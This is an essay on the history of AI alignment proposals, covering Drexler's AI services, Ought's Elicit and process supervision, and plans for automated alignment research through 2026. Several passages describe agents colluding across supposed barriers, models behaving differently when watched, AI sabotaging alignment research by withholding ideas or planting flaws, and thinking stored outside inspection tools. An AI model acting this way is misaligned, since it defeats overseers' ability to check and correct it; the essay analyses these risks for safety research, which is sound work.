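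Alexander expected pressure to build agents because a service that improves a paperclip factory by 10 per cent is less effective than an agent that invents a new way to make paperclips. He said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler answered that a full set of services would have every useful ability an agent has, since any ability can become a service. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle which would be cheaper to build, which matters to buyers.

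The line between services and agents is also unclear, since a service may itself be an agent. Suppose a company buys a service to run its business for a year and raise profits. The task has a client, a budget and a deadline, but to do it well the service has to make long plans, control money and deal with anybody who gets in its way, which are the features that made people afraid of agents. Drexler admitted that there was no sharp boundary, and he expected someone to build dangerous agents eventually. He hoped that very capable services would exist by then and help people detect and contain those agents. The order of events therefore matters a great deal, because this defence won't be ready if the first very capable systems are agents.

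### What language models changed

By 2023 Drexler thought that his general picture had held up well, though the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but the same language model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He pointed out that developers could still easily fit a general model to a narrow role with extra training or instructions.

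He also conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build, because they showed that one system could have a very wide range of abilities. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. It did not reassure him that language models have no goals of their own, since a model that can imitate almost any character can also imitate one that wants to take over the world. He still argued that a group of models in limited roles, with people choosing between their proposals, would be safer than one powerful agent and just as useful.

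### The laboratories in 2026

The leading AI companies now run large numbers of agents at once, most of them doing bounded work such as fixing a bug or running an experiment. People still set the research priorities, though the companies have begun to measure how much of the work the agents lead. This looks a lot like Drexler's research process, because AI is speeding up AI development through many separate tasks, and each new model comes from a company's training process rather than from an older model rewriting itself.

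Drexler was largely right about how automated research would be organised. But he described agents as a product that such research could do without, and companies now use agents to carry it out. These agents plan, use tools and work for hours without a person approving each step, much as Branwen predicted.

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and cooperated.

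Drexler's argument about collusion applied to systems with different histories and opposing aims, so this finding doesn't refute it. But agents that come from one company and work on the same kind of task are likely to have neither. The finding does count against his expectation that good engineering would produce these conditions by itself. Copies of one good model are cheaper than ten different models, so companies have a lasting incentive to choose the setup that makes collusion easiest. In 2023 Drexler still described communication between models as optional. It is optional for the developer only if the barriers between the models work, so anyone who relies on independent critics now has to test those barriers.

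### What services keep from the oracle

Bounded tasks serve much of the purpose that *reset* served for the oracle. A service works on one task, and Drexler preferred fixed copies that carry no memory from one problem to the next. He didn't make this a rule, though, and a service that manages a hospital's pumps for a year can't start afresh each day. Drexler's proposal also includes *comparison of separate oracles*, almost unchanged except that he added critics with a reason to disagree.

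Drexler dropped *answers only*, since services may drive cars or run laboratories, though he kept it for strategic advice. He also dropped *confinement*. He thought it was unrealistic to picture one AI system in a box with people outside, because far more AI would exist outside the box than inside it. Other systems of similar ability would have to keep a dangerous one in check.

Drexler replaces *narrow output* with limits on what each component knows and how much computing it can use. He replaces *random checking* with tests before release and monitoring afterwards, which can cover every case but may miss a system that behaves differently once it is in use. His rule for advisers resembles *counterfactual scoring*, since neither the adviser nor the oracle gains by making the case in which it is scored more likely. But the adviser earns its score when the client follows its advice, so it could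 use its scored answers to manipulate the client, whereas no one reads the oracle's scored answers.

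## Ought's move to language models and Elicit, from 2020

Someone had to spend time on every small question in Ought's trees. A language model could do this work instead, and in June 2020 OpenAI brought out GPT-3, which had learned from a body of text hundreds of billions of words long. Byun and Stuhlmüller, two of Ought's leaders, recall in an essay for the OECD that it could translate, answer questions and do many other tasks without special training for each. Ought could now give a model the small tasks it had been paying people to do, get replies within seconds and repeat the same task on thousands of documents. But models also made up information, and Ought spent much of the next three years trying to find and prevent their mistakes.

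### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought first built its new tool, Elicit, for forecasting. With LessWrong, Ought let authors put interactive predictions into their posts, and it collected people's forecasts of when AGI would arrive and the assumptions behind them. In December 2020 Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* announced features for the earlier steps of a forecaster's work, such as finding publications. Users could teach Elicit a new task with a few examples and no code, and Elicit would then apply it to thousands of publications. This amounts to one level of an Ought tree, with a copy of the model in every workspace.

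Ought soon made research Elicit's main use. Ought's *Elicit* (April 2022) explains that about 30 per cent of the researchers who signed up most wanted help with literature reviews. Medicine also has a written procedure, the systematic review, for finding, judging and combining all the studies on a question. Ought could therefore copy that procedure and compare its results with finished reviews. It spent about seven months building the literature tool, and by April 2022 about 1,500 people were using it each month.

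### Does caffeine lengthen life?

Suppose a researcher had asked the 2022 version of Elicit whether caffeine lengthens life. Elicit would have divided the work into about ten small tasks, including these:

1. A language model ranks papers by how likely they are to answer the question, so a paper on coffee and death rates can appear even if it never uses the word "longevity".
2. For each of the top papers, a model reads the abstract and writes one sentence that answers the question.
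3. Another step predicts whether the abstract's answer is closer to yes or no, and labels the paper as a randomised trial, a review or something else.
4. A model extracts details such as who took part, where, what they received and what the authors measured. The researcher can add questions.
5. Elicit looks through later papers that cite the study for any that seem to criticise its methods.

The result is a table with a row for each paper and a column for each question. The researcher reads it, opens the papers that matter and draws the conclusion. Ought planned for Elicit to write the procedure too. For the caffeine question, it might propose searching 1,000 papers and keeping randomised trials published after 2015 with at least 100 human participants. The researcher could change any of these steps before Elicit ran them.

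The second step caused the most trouble. GPT-3 had the whole abstract and could have copied the best sentence, but it often wrote something irrelevant or unsupported. Ought trained it on examples, which made its sentences more relevant but at first made it invent more unsupported claims, until better examples reduced them. When a reader asked about this in 2022, Ought put the rate of misrepresentation at about 10 per cent and called it "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, a table of ten papers has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one false summary.

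### Supervise process, not outcomes

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun explain why Ought didn't train one model on thousands of questions and finished reviews to write a review for a given question. They distinguish outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, from process-based systems, in which people divide the task into steps they understand and check each step.

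People often trust a process before they have seen any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. By contrast, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of the game but need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise, because training shaped it only to help the whole program win.

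Stuhlmüller and Byun argue as follows:

- For long-range forecasts, policy and theoretical research, results come too late or never, so a system cannot learn from them. If people can divide these tasks into short steps, a system can learn the steps.
- Where results can be measured, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to raise the measurement that nobody wants, such as tampering with sensors.
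- Once developers have settled on one kind of system it is hard to change, especially if it is outcome-based.
- Nobody knows yet which kind the most powerful systems will be, so work on process-based systems is urgent.

They said almost none of this was new and gave most of the credit to Christiano and the researcher Jonathan Uesato. They placed Drexler's AI services somewhere in the middle, because each service has a role that people understand but learns from its results.

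The first claim depends on factored cognition, because somebody has to divide a thirty-year forecast into steps that people can judge. Ought's experiments with people had not shown that this is possible. The second claim also has a gap, because a system rewarded for steps that look right may learn to produce steps that look right but are wrong, just as an agent that maximises approval tends to find the actions its overseer overrates.

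Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves raised the main objection, that training on outcomes will almost always do better on any single measure. Developers can start with a system made of readable steps and then adjust all the steps together to raise the final score. In Elicit, for example, the search step might learn to prefer papers that are easy to summarise, because users rate those summaries highly. The score rises, but the step no longer looks for the most relevant papers. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to ones trained as a whole, which by then performed much better.

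They replied that a process-based system could protect itself. One part would propose changes, and another would reject any change that blurred a component's role, even if it improved the results. A commenter asked why anyone running such a system would add this rule when customers were asking for better results. The commenter placed more hope in cost, since one general vision component can serve many kinds of robot, and its developers can share the expense of training it. Another commenter doubted that people could predict a program with thousands of readable steps more easily than a system whose single objective they knew.

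Developers have since taught language models to reason, largely by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming, which supports the objection. Training on an overseer's approval of each step, as in MONA, is still mostly experimental.

### Finding the placebo

Ought tested how well readable steps worked on questions Elicit's users were asking. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with Elicit's existing method, in which one program picked the paragraph of a paper that seemed most relevant and a later version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. They then improved the program step by step and tested it on papers they had set aside. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

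| Question | Answers tested | Elicit's method | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55 | 86 |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

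In each round, a developer ran the program on papers with known answers, looked for the step that had failed, and changed it before running the program again. People had to write most of the known answers by hand. One run could involve hundreds or thousands of calls to a model, so Ought built a tool called ICE that displays the calls as a tree, with each call's input and output text.

This inspection revealed causes of error that the final scores did not show. The original method gave the wrong answer about a placebo for 14 trials. All 14 had used one, and the program had missed the paragraph that best described it. The new program asked about a placebo in every paragraph and combined the answers. On the question of how well patients kept to their treatment, the original method wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, each time because it had picked the wrong paragraph. The researchers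 therefore had the model estimate, for each paragraph, how likely it was to answer "not mentioned". They then gave the model every paragraph where this was unlikely enough, along with a few examples of good answers. The examples often led the model to include figures, such as an average daily intake of about 400 kcal, where it might otherwise have written only that compliance was good.

The gains are real but narrower than the table suggests. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" answered the first question correctly 94 per cent of the time, getting only two fewer papers right than the final program, though it could rarely identify the placebo. The researchers also wrote steps that copied their own reasoning, in which the model listed the trial's groups and checked whether one received a placebo, but these contributed almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from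 finding the right parts of a long paper for a model that could read only a little text at once, and later models can read the whole paper.

The tests also don't support the claim that matters most for alignment, that people can supervise a program's steps when nobody knows the answer, as with a thirty-year forecast. Ought's developers always knew the correct answers and used them to decide which changes to keep, though not to train the model directly. The tests do show that people can repair a program whose steps they can read.

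Readable steps are useful only if the answer depends on them. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that a model can write out its reasoning and then reach its answer in some other way. To rule this out, a developer can give the written reasoning to a second model call that has no other way to work out the answer. Elicit's separate steps allow this, but it isn't possible when a model reasons and answers in a single call.

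The team warned that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process-based training on performance. They hoped models would take over dividing tasks and finding errors, while people could still understand each step.

### The company

In September 2023 Ought (2023) made Elicit an independent public benefit corporation, a business whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Ought sold the company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake. Because several people were moving to the buyer, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, as board members with no interest in the new company. They argued that a company could raise the money to grow and that Ought's stake made the sale financially sensible. Elicit raised $9 million at the outset and reported 200,000 users a month,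 more than 100 times as many as in April 2022.

By October 2026 Elicit claimed that more than 5 million researchers trusted it, and its search covered 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. In August it introduced a research agent that also searches the web, public databases and a customer's own files, and produces reports, data analyses and slides. A feature added in September updates a piece of research as new evidence appears.

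### How accurate is it?

In May 2026 Elicit reported that, across 994 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews known for strict methods), its search found 95 per cent of the relevant studies and its data extraction was 96 per cent accurate.

Independent tests of earlier versions were less favourable. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions from four published reviews in February and March 2025. On average, Elicit found 39.5 per cent of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5 per cent for the original searches. However, about 42 per cent of the papers Elicit selected were relevant, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of those the human reviewers had to screen.

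One of the four questions was about the health risks of vaping for people aged 10 to 24. Elicit listed the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and proposed selection criteria, which the researchers could correct. It then scored each paper on each criterion in a spreadsheet and selected 38. These included only 14 of the 56 papers in the original review, plus two relevant papers that the reviewers had missed.

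Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 papers that the originals had included. It rejected 34 of these in the spreadsheet, where a user can see the reason and overrule it. One of them met every criterion but was rejected because it scored exactly 4.8 and the rule required more than 4.8. The other 91 never reached the spreadsheet. Lau and Golder noted that this first selection was less transparent and harder to reproduce than an ordinary database search. Elicit lost most of the papers in the step that users could inspect least, which is the kind of step Ought had wanted people to supervise.

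The company's figure of 95 per cent and Lau and Golder's 39.5 per cent may both be right, since the product changed in the year between them and the tests were different. Another independent test would be needed to show how much of the gap comes from improvements to the product.

Elicit has done better at extracting data than at searching. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested it on 30 articles that two people had already read independently. Elicit was right 92 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time on the result that each review was most interested in. It reported something false in 4 of 90 cases. ChatGPT, a general chatbot, did about as well, so the study found no clear advantage in a specialised tool. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language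 Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that half of Elicit's extractions differed from the human reviewer's or matched them only in part, and advised people to check its work.

Researchers who used Elicit in 2026 reviews have checked its extractions. In *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, three reviewers divided all of the extractions among themselves and checked them. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* reports disagreements between Elicit and people in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9 per cent of individual entries.

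### Alignment researchers as users

Ought listed alignment research among the long-term tasks Elicit should help with, and in April 2022 it announced a prize for alignment research tasks, according to LessWrong's index page *Ought*. But that month, a user commented that Elicit was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment. The user had mostly stopped using it for alignment after a few searches found nothing, because much of that work appeared on forums Elicit didn't cover. At least 8 per cent of Elicit's users then had links to the rationality or effective altruism communities, where many alignment researchers come from.

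The research agent now searches the web, so it may be able to find those forum posts. However, the company aims its product mainly at drug makers, universities, manufacturers and governments, and it doesn't publish separate user figures for alignment researchers. Elicit has probably helped some of them as it helps other scientists, but there is little sign that it has changed how they work.

Ought also hoped to help alignment indirectly, by showing that a system made of readable steps could succeed. Elicit succeeded commercially, but it is harder to tell whether it is still the kind of system Ought meant. Elicit says its agent runs on a "proprietary harness", the software around the models, which it trained to avoid reasoning mistakes. It is unclear from this description whether the training rewarded good steps or good results. Elicit also has competitors, so it faces the commercial pressure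 that Stuhlmüller and Byun expected to favour results.

### Safeguards in a product

Elicit meets the *answers only* restriction when a scientist reads its report and decides what to do. But since July 2026 other companies' AI agents have been able to call Elicit directly, and an agent may act on an answer that nobody has read.

Elicit's agent is no longer *confined*. The early Elicit read papers from a database, while the agent reads live web pages and private files, and somebody could write a web page to mislead it. The yes-or-no labels are still *narrow output*, but long reports and slides are not. *Reset* is weaker because the early version started each question afresh, whereas users can now keep a shared library and have the agent update old work.

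Elicit does not use *counterfactual scoring*. People read its answers, and in 2022 Ought planned to use their feedback to improve it, so a later version could learn what pleases readers.

*Random checking* works well for the claims in an answer, because Elicit links them to sentences in the sources and a reader can check any of them afterwards. But it doesn't reveal omissions, so a user who checked every citation in the vaping table would not have learned that 42 relevant reviews were missing. Millions of people use the same search, so many reviews could omit the same studies.

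Elicit doesn't provide *comparison of separate oracles*, but its users can do the comparison themselves. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit or ChatGPT made an error at 20 of the 90 data points, and both made the same error at only one of these. Comparing their answers would have exposed the other 19 without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand. The errors were unintentional and came from two different products, so the result is little evidence about systems that have a reason to lie. The researchers proposed a similar arrangement for reviews, in which AI replaces one of the two people who extract the data, and the replaced person settles disagreements between the AI and the remaining extractor.

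## AI systems as alignment researchers, from 2018

Elicit finds and summarises papers, but its users still choose the question and draw the conclusion. An automated alignment researcher would do all of the research itself, from proposing ideas to running experiments and reporting results. The best-known plans for such a system date from 2022 and 2023. They build on Christiano's earlier view, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and each generation of systems helps to align the next.

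### Passing the torch

In October 2018 Christiano, by then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an interview to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018). He expected machines to eventually make most of the world's decisions, and said humans would "pass the torch" to AI systems that might want different things. He thought mishandling this transition was the easiest way, apart from extinction, to permanently send civilisation in a bad direction. He later told Filan that a failure would be like a world with ten bad employees for every human.

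Competition explains why people would hand over so much. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a country ten years ahead in technology will claim more of the resources that nobody owns yet, so the others would lose out by going slowly. He guessed that the problem might still be a third as large without rivalry, because people would want nicer things next year.

The same pressure affects single decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they don't understand and lose much of what the system could do for them. Amplification was meant to avoid this choice, but Christiano said that by the end of training the human's role would be minimal.

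Christiano thought machines might take over research early in this process. A program far simpler than an insect's brain beats every human at chess, because human brains did not evolve for chess. They did not evolve for physics either, so he found it conceivable that a system no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people at it. He also guessed that only about two years might separate AI with a large economic effect from AI that can do everything. On that view, people would have capable research assistants for only a short time before they had superintelligence.

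On this view, Christiano's test of success was to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it, not to guarantee that all future intelligences would be aligned (Bergal 2019). He later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would like to separate building advanced AI from deciding to hand over to it, because development will probably be fast, whereas people would naturally want several generations to decide what should succeed them.

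### Five success stories

In 2019 Wei Dai noticed that safety researchers used similar phrases for very different aims. He proposed asking each of them for a "success story", a scenario in which their work leads to a good outcome. He collected five such stories, and the table gives his ratings of three features.

| Story | What the AI does | Difficulty of making it safe | Lead needed over rivals | Reliance on people's good judgment |
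|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | Very high | High | Low |
| Pivotal tool | Performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | Medium | High | High |
| Corrigible contender | Serves its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AI systems | High | None | High |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves similar problems while world powers limit more capable AI | Low | None | Medium |
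| Research assistant | Helps a leading project to do research and extend its lead | Low | Low | Medium |

The pivotal tool is Bostrom's oracle or genie, and the corrigible contender is Christiano's act-based agent. The research assistant differs from the others because it is an intermediate step that makes one of the other outcomes easier to reach, which is partly why it appears to require so little in the table. The project faces the difficulty again when it uses the research to build a more powerful system.

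Dai's assistant could be an oracle, an imitation of a human or a set of narrow programs that earn money for more computers and staff. It could speed up safety research or research that makes AI more capable. If it mostly sped up the second, the project would increase its lead and still not know how to align what it built. The difference between the two kinds of research matters for the results of 2026, which mostly measure AI research in general.

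### Reading the model, or keeping it away from people

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) judges each proposal on four criteria: whether people would like a system that achieved its training objective, whether training would produce a system with that objective, whether a team could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Building nothing is safe but fails the last criterion. Two of the 11 proposals come closest to the caution of oracle AI, because one avoids building an agent and the other avoids teaching the system about people.

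In *microscope AI*, developers train a model to predict data and then study its internals to learn what it has found, rather than asking it for answers. For example, a model might predict which patients will develop a kidney disease, and researchers might find that it relies on an unfamiliar combination of two blood measurements. They could publish the combination, and doctors could use it to make better decisions without consulting the model. Hubinger took the idea from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Olah compares this work to looking through a telescope, which teaches an astronomer a little about telescopes and much more about stars.

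Microscope AI requires tools that can confirm that the model only predicts and never searches for the best way to reach a goal. Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate prediction from search. A good model of the world should be able to work out the best action for some person in some situation, and it probably has to search to do that. Microscope AI also can't do work that involves thousands of small decisions, since a person has to make each one. It suits jobs with a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing AI research, where an expert with better knowledge may be enough.

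*STEM AI* answers questions only about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train it on abstract problems, such as how a protein folds, and use tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. A system with no detailed model of human beings would be much worse at deceiving them. It could still be very valuable if it designed new medicines or materials.

Hubinger objected that a system that reasons only about engineering might still design another system that reasons about people. His more damaging objection here is that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help with alignment research, because aligning AI with people requires reasoning about people. Its inventions might even make matters worse if they made powerful AI easier to build without making alignment easier. (He suggested that it might work on technologies such as copying a human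 brain into a computer, though he was unsure this would help.) Developers of the leading systems have since done the opposite and trained them on vast amounts of human writing. These systems can therefore discuss alignment, and they have learned a great deal about the people who check their work.

### A model between two groups of people

Such models raised the question of how to get the best work out of them. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used health advice as an example. GPT-3 had been trained on far more text about illness than the strangers on an internet forum had read, but when somebody asked it for advice, it continued the text as one of those strangers might have. It seemed to have knowledge that its answers left out, and a user with less knowledge than GPT-3 couldn't easily tell whether an answer was the best it could give. Cotra called the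 general task "aligning narrowly superhuman models", by which she meant getting a group of people to train a model well on a task where it may already outperform them.

Her proposed experiment, sandwiching, places the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. One of her examples was translation between English and French:

1. People fluent in both languages train a model to translate. Its performance sets the target.
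2. People who know only English, perhaps with a dictionary, train the same starting model. They can use any help that the researchers devise, except help from a French speaker. The model might explain an idiom, workers might each check one phrase, or two copies of the model might argue over a sentence.
3. The researchers compare the two results. If the English speakers come close to the target, the help has made up for what they don't know.

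The fluent speakers only grade the experiment. Nobody will be able to do this once a system is better than every human, so Cotra wanted to develop the methods while experts could still catch the mistakes. A company that just wanted a good translator would hire the fluent speakers and skip the second step. Cotra also wanted methods that would work for any subject and wouldn't need much more human labour for a model 10 or 100 times as large.

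Cotra conceded that the proposal did little to address models that behave well in training because they know people are watching. She hoped that minor cases would appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them, and argued that other kinds of experimental work did no better. Yudkowsky doubted her suggestion that this research might uncover a single clean method that works at every level of ability, and thought the people then working on the problem could not find one. Wentworth, who had pointed to lawyers and their clients as evidence that non-experts rarely get expert results, expected the most impressive demonstrations to be the ones that avoided the hard part. A model that has learned to look good will pass if human feedback also decides whether a project has succeeded.

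That last complaint applies less to a proper sandwiching experiment, because experts judge whether it worked. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in which people answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People working with an unreliable chatbot did better than either did alone. This is encouraging, but the chatbot's mistakes were unintentional, and nobody had trained it to win the approval of those particular people.

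### Would it be safe to ask for a plan?

A system that does alignment research has to be capable enough to help and safe enough to use before alignment is solved. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a long conversation in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, debated whether any system could be both. Much of it concerned a system that only outputs research or plans and takes no other action.

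Ngo's case that such a system could be safe enough runs roughly as follows:

1. Good research requires a system to work out the consequences of possible actions.
2. Working out consequences is different from choosing one's own actions to bring about a result. Someone could describe a hypothetical situation and ask for the best plan in it, and the system could find one without wanting anybody to carry it out.
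3. Humans combine the two because evolution rewarded people for acting successfully in the world. Training that rewards good answers may produce the reasoning long before it produces strong goals.
4. There may therefore be a period in which AI systems contribute a great deal to alignment research and are not yet dangerous.

Yudkowsky's case against it starts from what the plan has to achieve:

1. Someone will eventually build a dangerous system unless somebody prevents it, so a helpful system has to do something drastic enough to change that. His illustration was a plan to build tiny machines that melt the specialised chips on which AI runs.
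2. To find a plan like that, a system has to search an enormous number of possibilities for one that reaches the result in spite of every obstacle.
3. Gaining resources and preventing interference help with almost any result, so a powerful search tends to find plans that include them. This is a property of the search, whatever the system wants.
4. People can't reliably check a plan that they were far from able to find themselves. If they carry it out anyway, they act for the system much as its own limbs would.
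5. A planner is also a small step from an agent, since somebody only has to write a program that carries out the plans.

The last premise repeats Bostrom's remark that an oracle becomes a genie when people obey it. The argument depends most on the first premise. If modest help is enough, people can ask for small pieces of research and check each one, and the fourth premise matters much less. But if only a drastic act is enough, they have to trust a plan they don't understand. Ngo's distinction describes what a system could be like, but gives no way to test whether a particular system reasons without wanting anything.

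The systems developers built afterwards partly support both Ngo and Yudkowsky. Language models could explain, criticise and suggest experiments before they could pursue a goal for hours, which is the order Ngo expected. Within a few years, as Yudkowsky predicted in his last premise, companies turned these models into agents by putting them inside programs that carry out their suggestions and return the results.

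Cotra later defended a cautious version of the planner to 80,000 Hours. She would separate the AI that plans from the AI that acts, and pass on only the plans that make sense to people. People would then reject good plans that they couldn't understand, the same drawback Christiano had described with the particle accelerator.

In a December 2022 written discussion with Gabriel Alfour, published by Alfour's AI company, Conjecture, Christiano explained how he would supervise a planner. People would judge a random sample of the planner's decisions with the help of a supervisor, which is part of the same model and sees everything the planner sees. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the supervisor can mark that as risky. If the planner uses it anyway, both see the result. Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge a drastic plan unlike anything in its training. Christiano replied that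 whatever enabled the planner to devise the plan should also help the supervisor assess it.

Alfour's other worry applies directly to a system that does research. A model that keeps notes on the internet stores part of its thinking outside itself, where tools for inspecting the model can't find it. Christiano agreed in principle that even a pencil and paper could let a model think in ways it could not alone. The model and its pencil and paper together could deliberately take power from people even if nothing inside the model represented that aim.

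### The minimal viable product

The change in AI's role from helper to researcher is clearest in the work of Jan Leike, who was first author on the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling and had since moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version that customers can use. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (March 2022), Leike applied the term to the simplest AI system that could take over alignment research. People would only have to align a system about as good at alignment research as they are, and it could then help to solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

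Leike kept the assumption behind recursive reward modelling that judging work is easier than producing it, and ALBA's induction from each aligned system to a stronger one. But ALBA used the same method in every round, and the AI systems only supplied the labour. Leike's system was supposed to find better methods, including ones no human had thought of. This is a harder task, and it means nobody can examine the whole scheme beforehand, because the later parts don't exist yet.

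OpenAI adopted the idea in its alignment plan of August 2022, which had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. The first two parts came from recursive reward modelling, and the book summaries of 2021 were an early test of them. In the third, human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' work instead of producing their own. OpenAI argued that language models suited this work because they had already learned a lot about human values from their training data and were not, by themselves, agents with goals. This resembles Ngo's argument, but it depends on what models were like in 2022.

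The plan listed its weaknesses. An AI assistant that helps people judge other systems might amplify its own small faults. More seriously, the least capable system that could be useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous if misaligned, which would leave no safe period in which to use it.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power that the company had secured by then. The goal was an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI could run in large numbers. The team planned to develop a training method that didn't require people to be able to judge everything, to check the resulting system for hidden faults, and to test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks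 caught them. This last step resembles Armstrong's honey-pots, since both test a safeguard with a temptation or fault prepared in advance.

The team's first large experiment, in December 2023, borrowed from sandwiching but replaced the less knowledgeable people with a small model. This model, of about GPT-2's ability, labeled the training data for GPT-4. On language tasks, the best version of GPT-4 trained this way performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the small model. It learned much less about which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment showed that a strong model can sometimes avoid repeating a weak teacher's mistakes. But GPT-4 had already been trained on many human-written texts that contained the right answers, and a future system doing research beyond human knowledge would not have that advantage.

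Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after their team began, and the company disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on automating alignment research.

### Godzilla, and three ways to fail

In June 2022, between Leike's essay and OpenAI's plan, Wentworth called such proposals "Godzilla strategies", comparing them to fighting Godzilla by releasing another monster. Even if the second monster wins, the city has to survive the fight, and somebody then has to control the winner. If people can already control the AI they want help from, they already know most of what they hoped to learn from it.

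The comparison is fair to a plan that uses one superintelligence to restrain another, but less fair to Leike's, which starts with a system about as capable as the people who check it. A better question for his plan is whether those people can check enough of its work. If reviewing research takes a tenth as long as doing it, fifty reviewers can keep up with systems that do the work of 500 researchers. If the company runs enough copies to do the work of 50,000, the same reviewers can read 1 per cent of it, and other AI systems have to review the rest.

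Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, examined the idea most thoroughly in an April 2025 essay. He had earlier written that people who try to solve the whole alignment problem without serious help from AI will probably fail unless they are very lucky. In the essay, he thought people had a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and he divided the ways it could go wrong into three groups.

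*People may be unable to tell good research from bad.* The difficulty depends on the kind of research. Work that tries to improve a number, such as how often a model invents facts, is easiest to judge because a test shows whether the number improved. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but researchers have long practice at it. Conceptual work is hardest. If a system argues that a certain training method will keep a superintelligence honest in situations that have never occurred, no experiment can yet confirm the argument, and able people already disagree about such arguments, as Ngo and Yudkowsky did in their long exchange.

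An AI system with aims of its own could sabotage alignment research by holding back its best ideas or leaving a flaw in the method that will train its successor. Unlike ordinary mistakes, which tend to be scattered, a deliberate flaw would be where reviewers are least likely to look. The flaw could then pass to every later system.

*There may be too little time or effort.* Even if safe automation is possible, it takes computing power, data and months of unglamorous work, which a company in a race may spend on making its systems more capable instead. In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano guessed that companies would put 5 to 50 per cent of their investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. Alfour guessed 1 to 5 per cent.

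In response to the first problem, Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first, because people can check it, and using the results to get better at judging conceptual research and detecting sabotage. This is more cautious than asking a system to solve alignment outright, but it still depends on experiments with today's systems revealing something about systems that reason very differently. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such experiments can do this.

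### Results from 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten failures, in work that included a comparison with 28 humans. This is close to the easy end of Carlsmith's range, because reviewers can usually test whether a known failure has gone away. The result supports the claim that AI systems can do useful safety work, but it doesn't test whether people could recognise a sound argument about a failure that hasn't appeared yet.

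OpenAI announced a broader milestone in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that month that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

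Anthropic said later that month that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Like OpenAI's figures, these cover AI research as a whole, so they show that the kind of research assistant Dai described now exists, but not how much of its work concerns safety.

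An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less favourable. It gave agents the questions behind two research papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they fit Carlsmith's ordering, because the agents did well at the part a computer can check and badly at the part that needs an expert's judgment.

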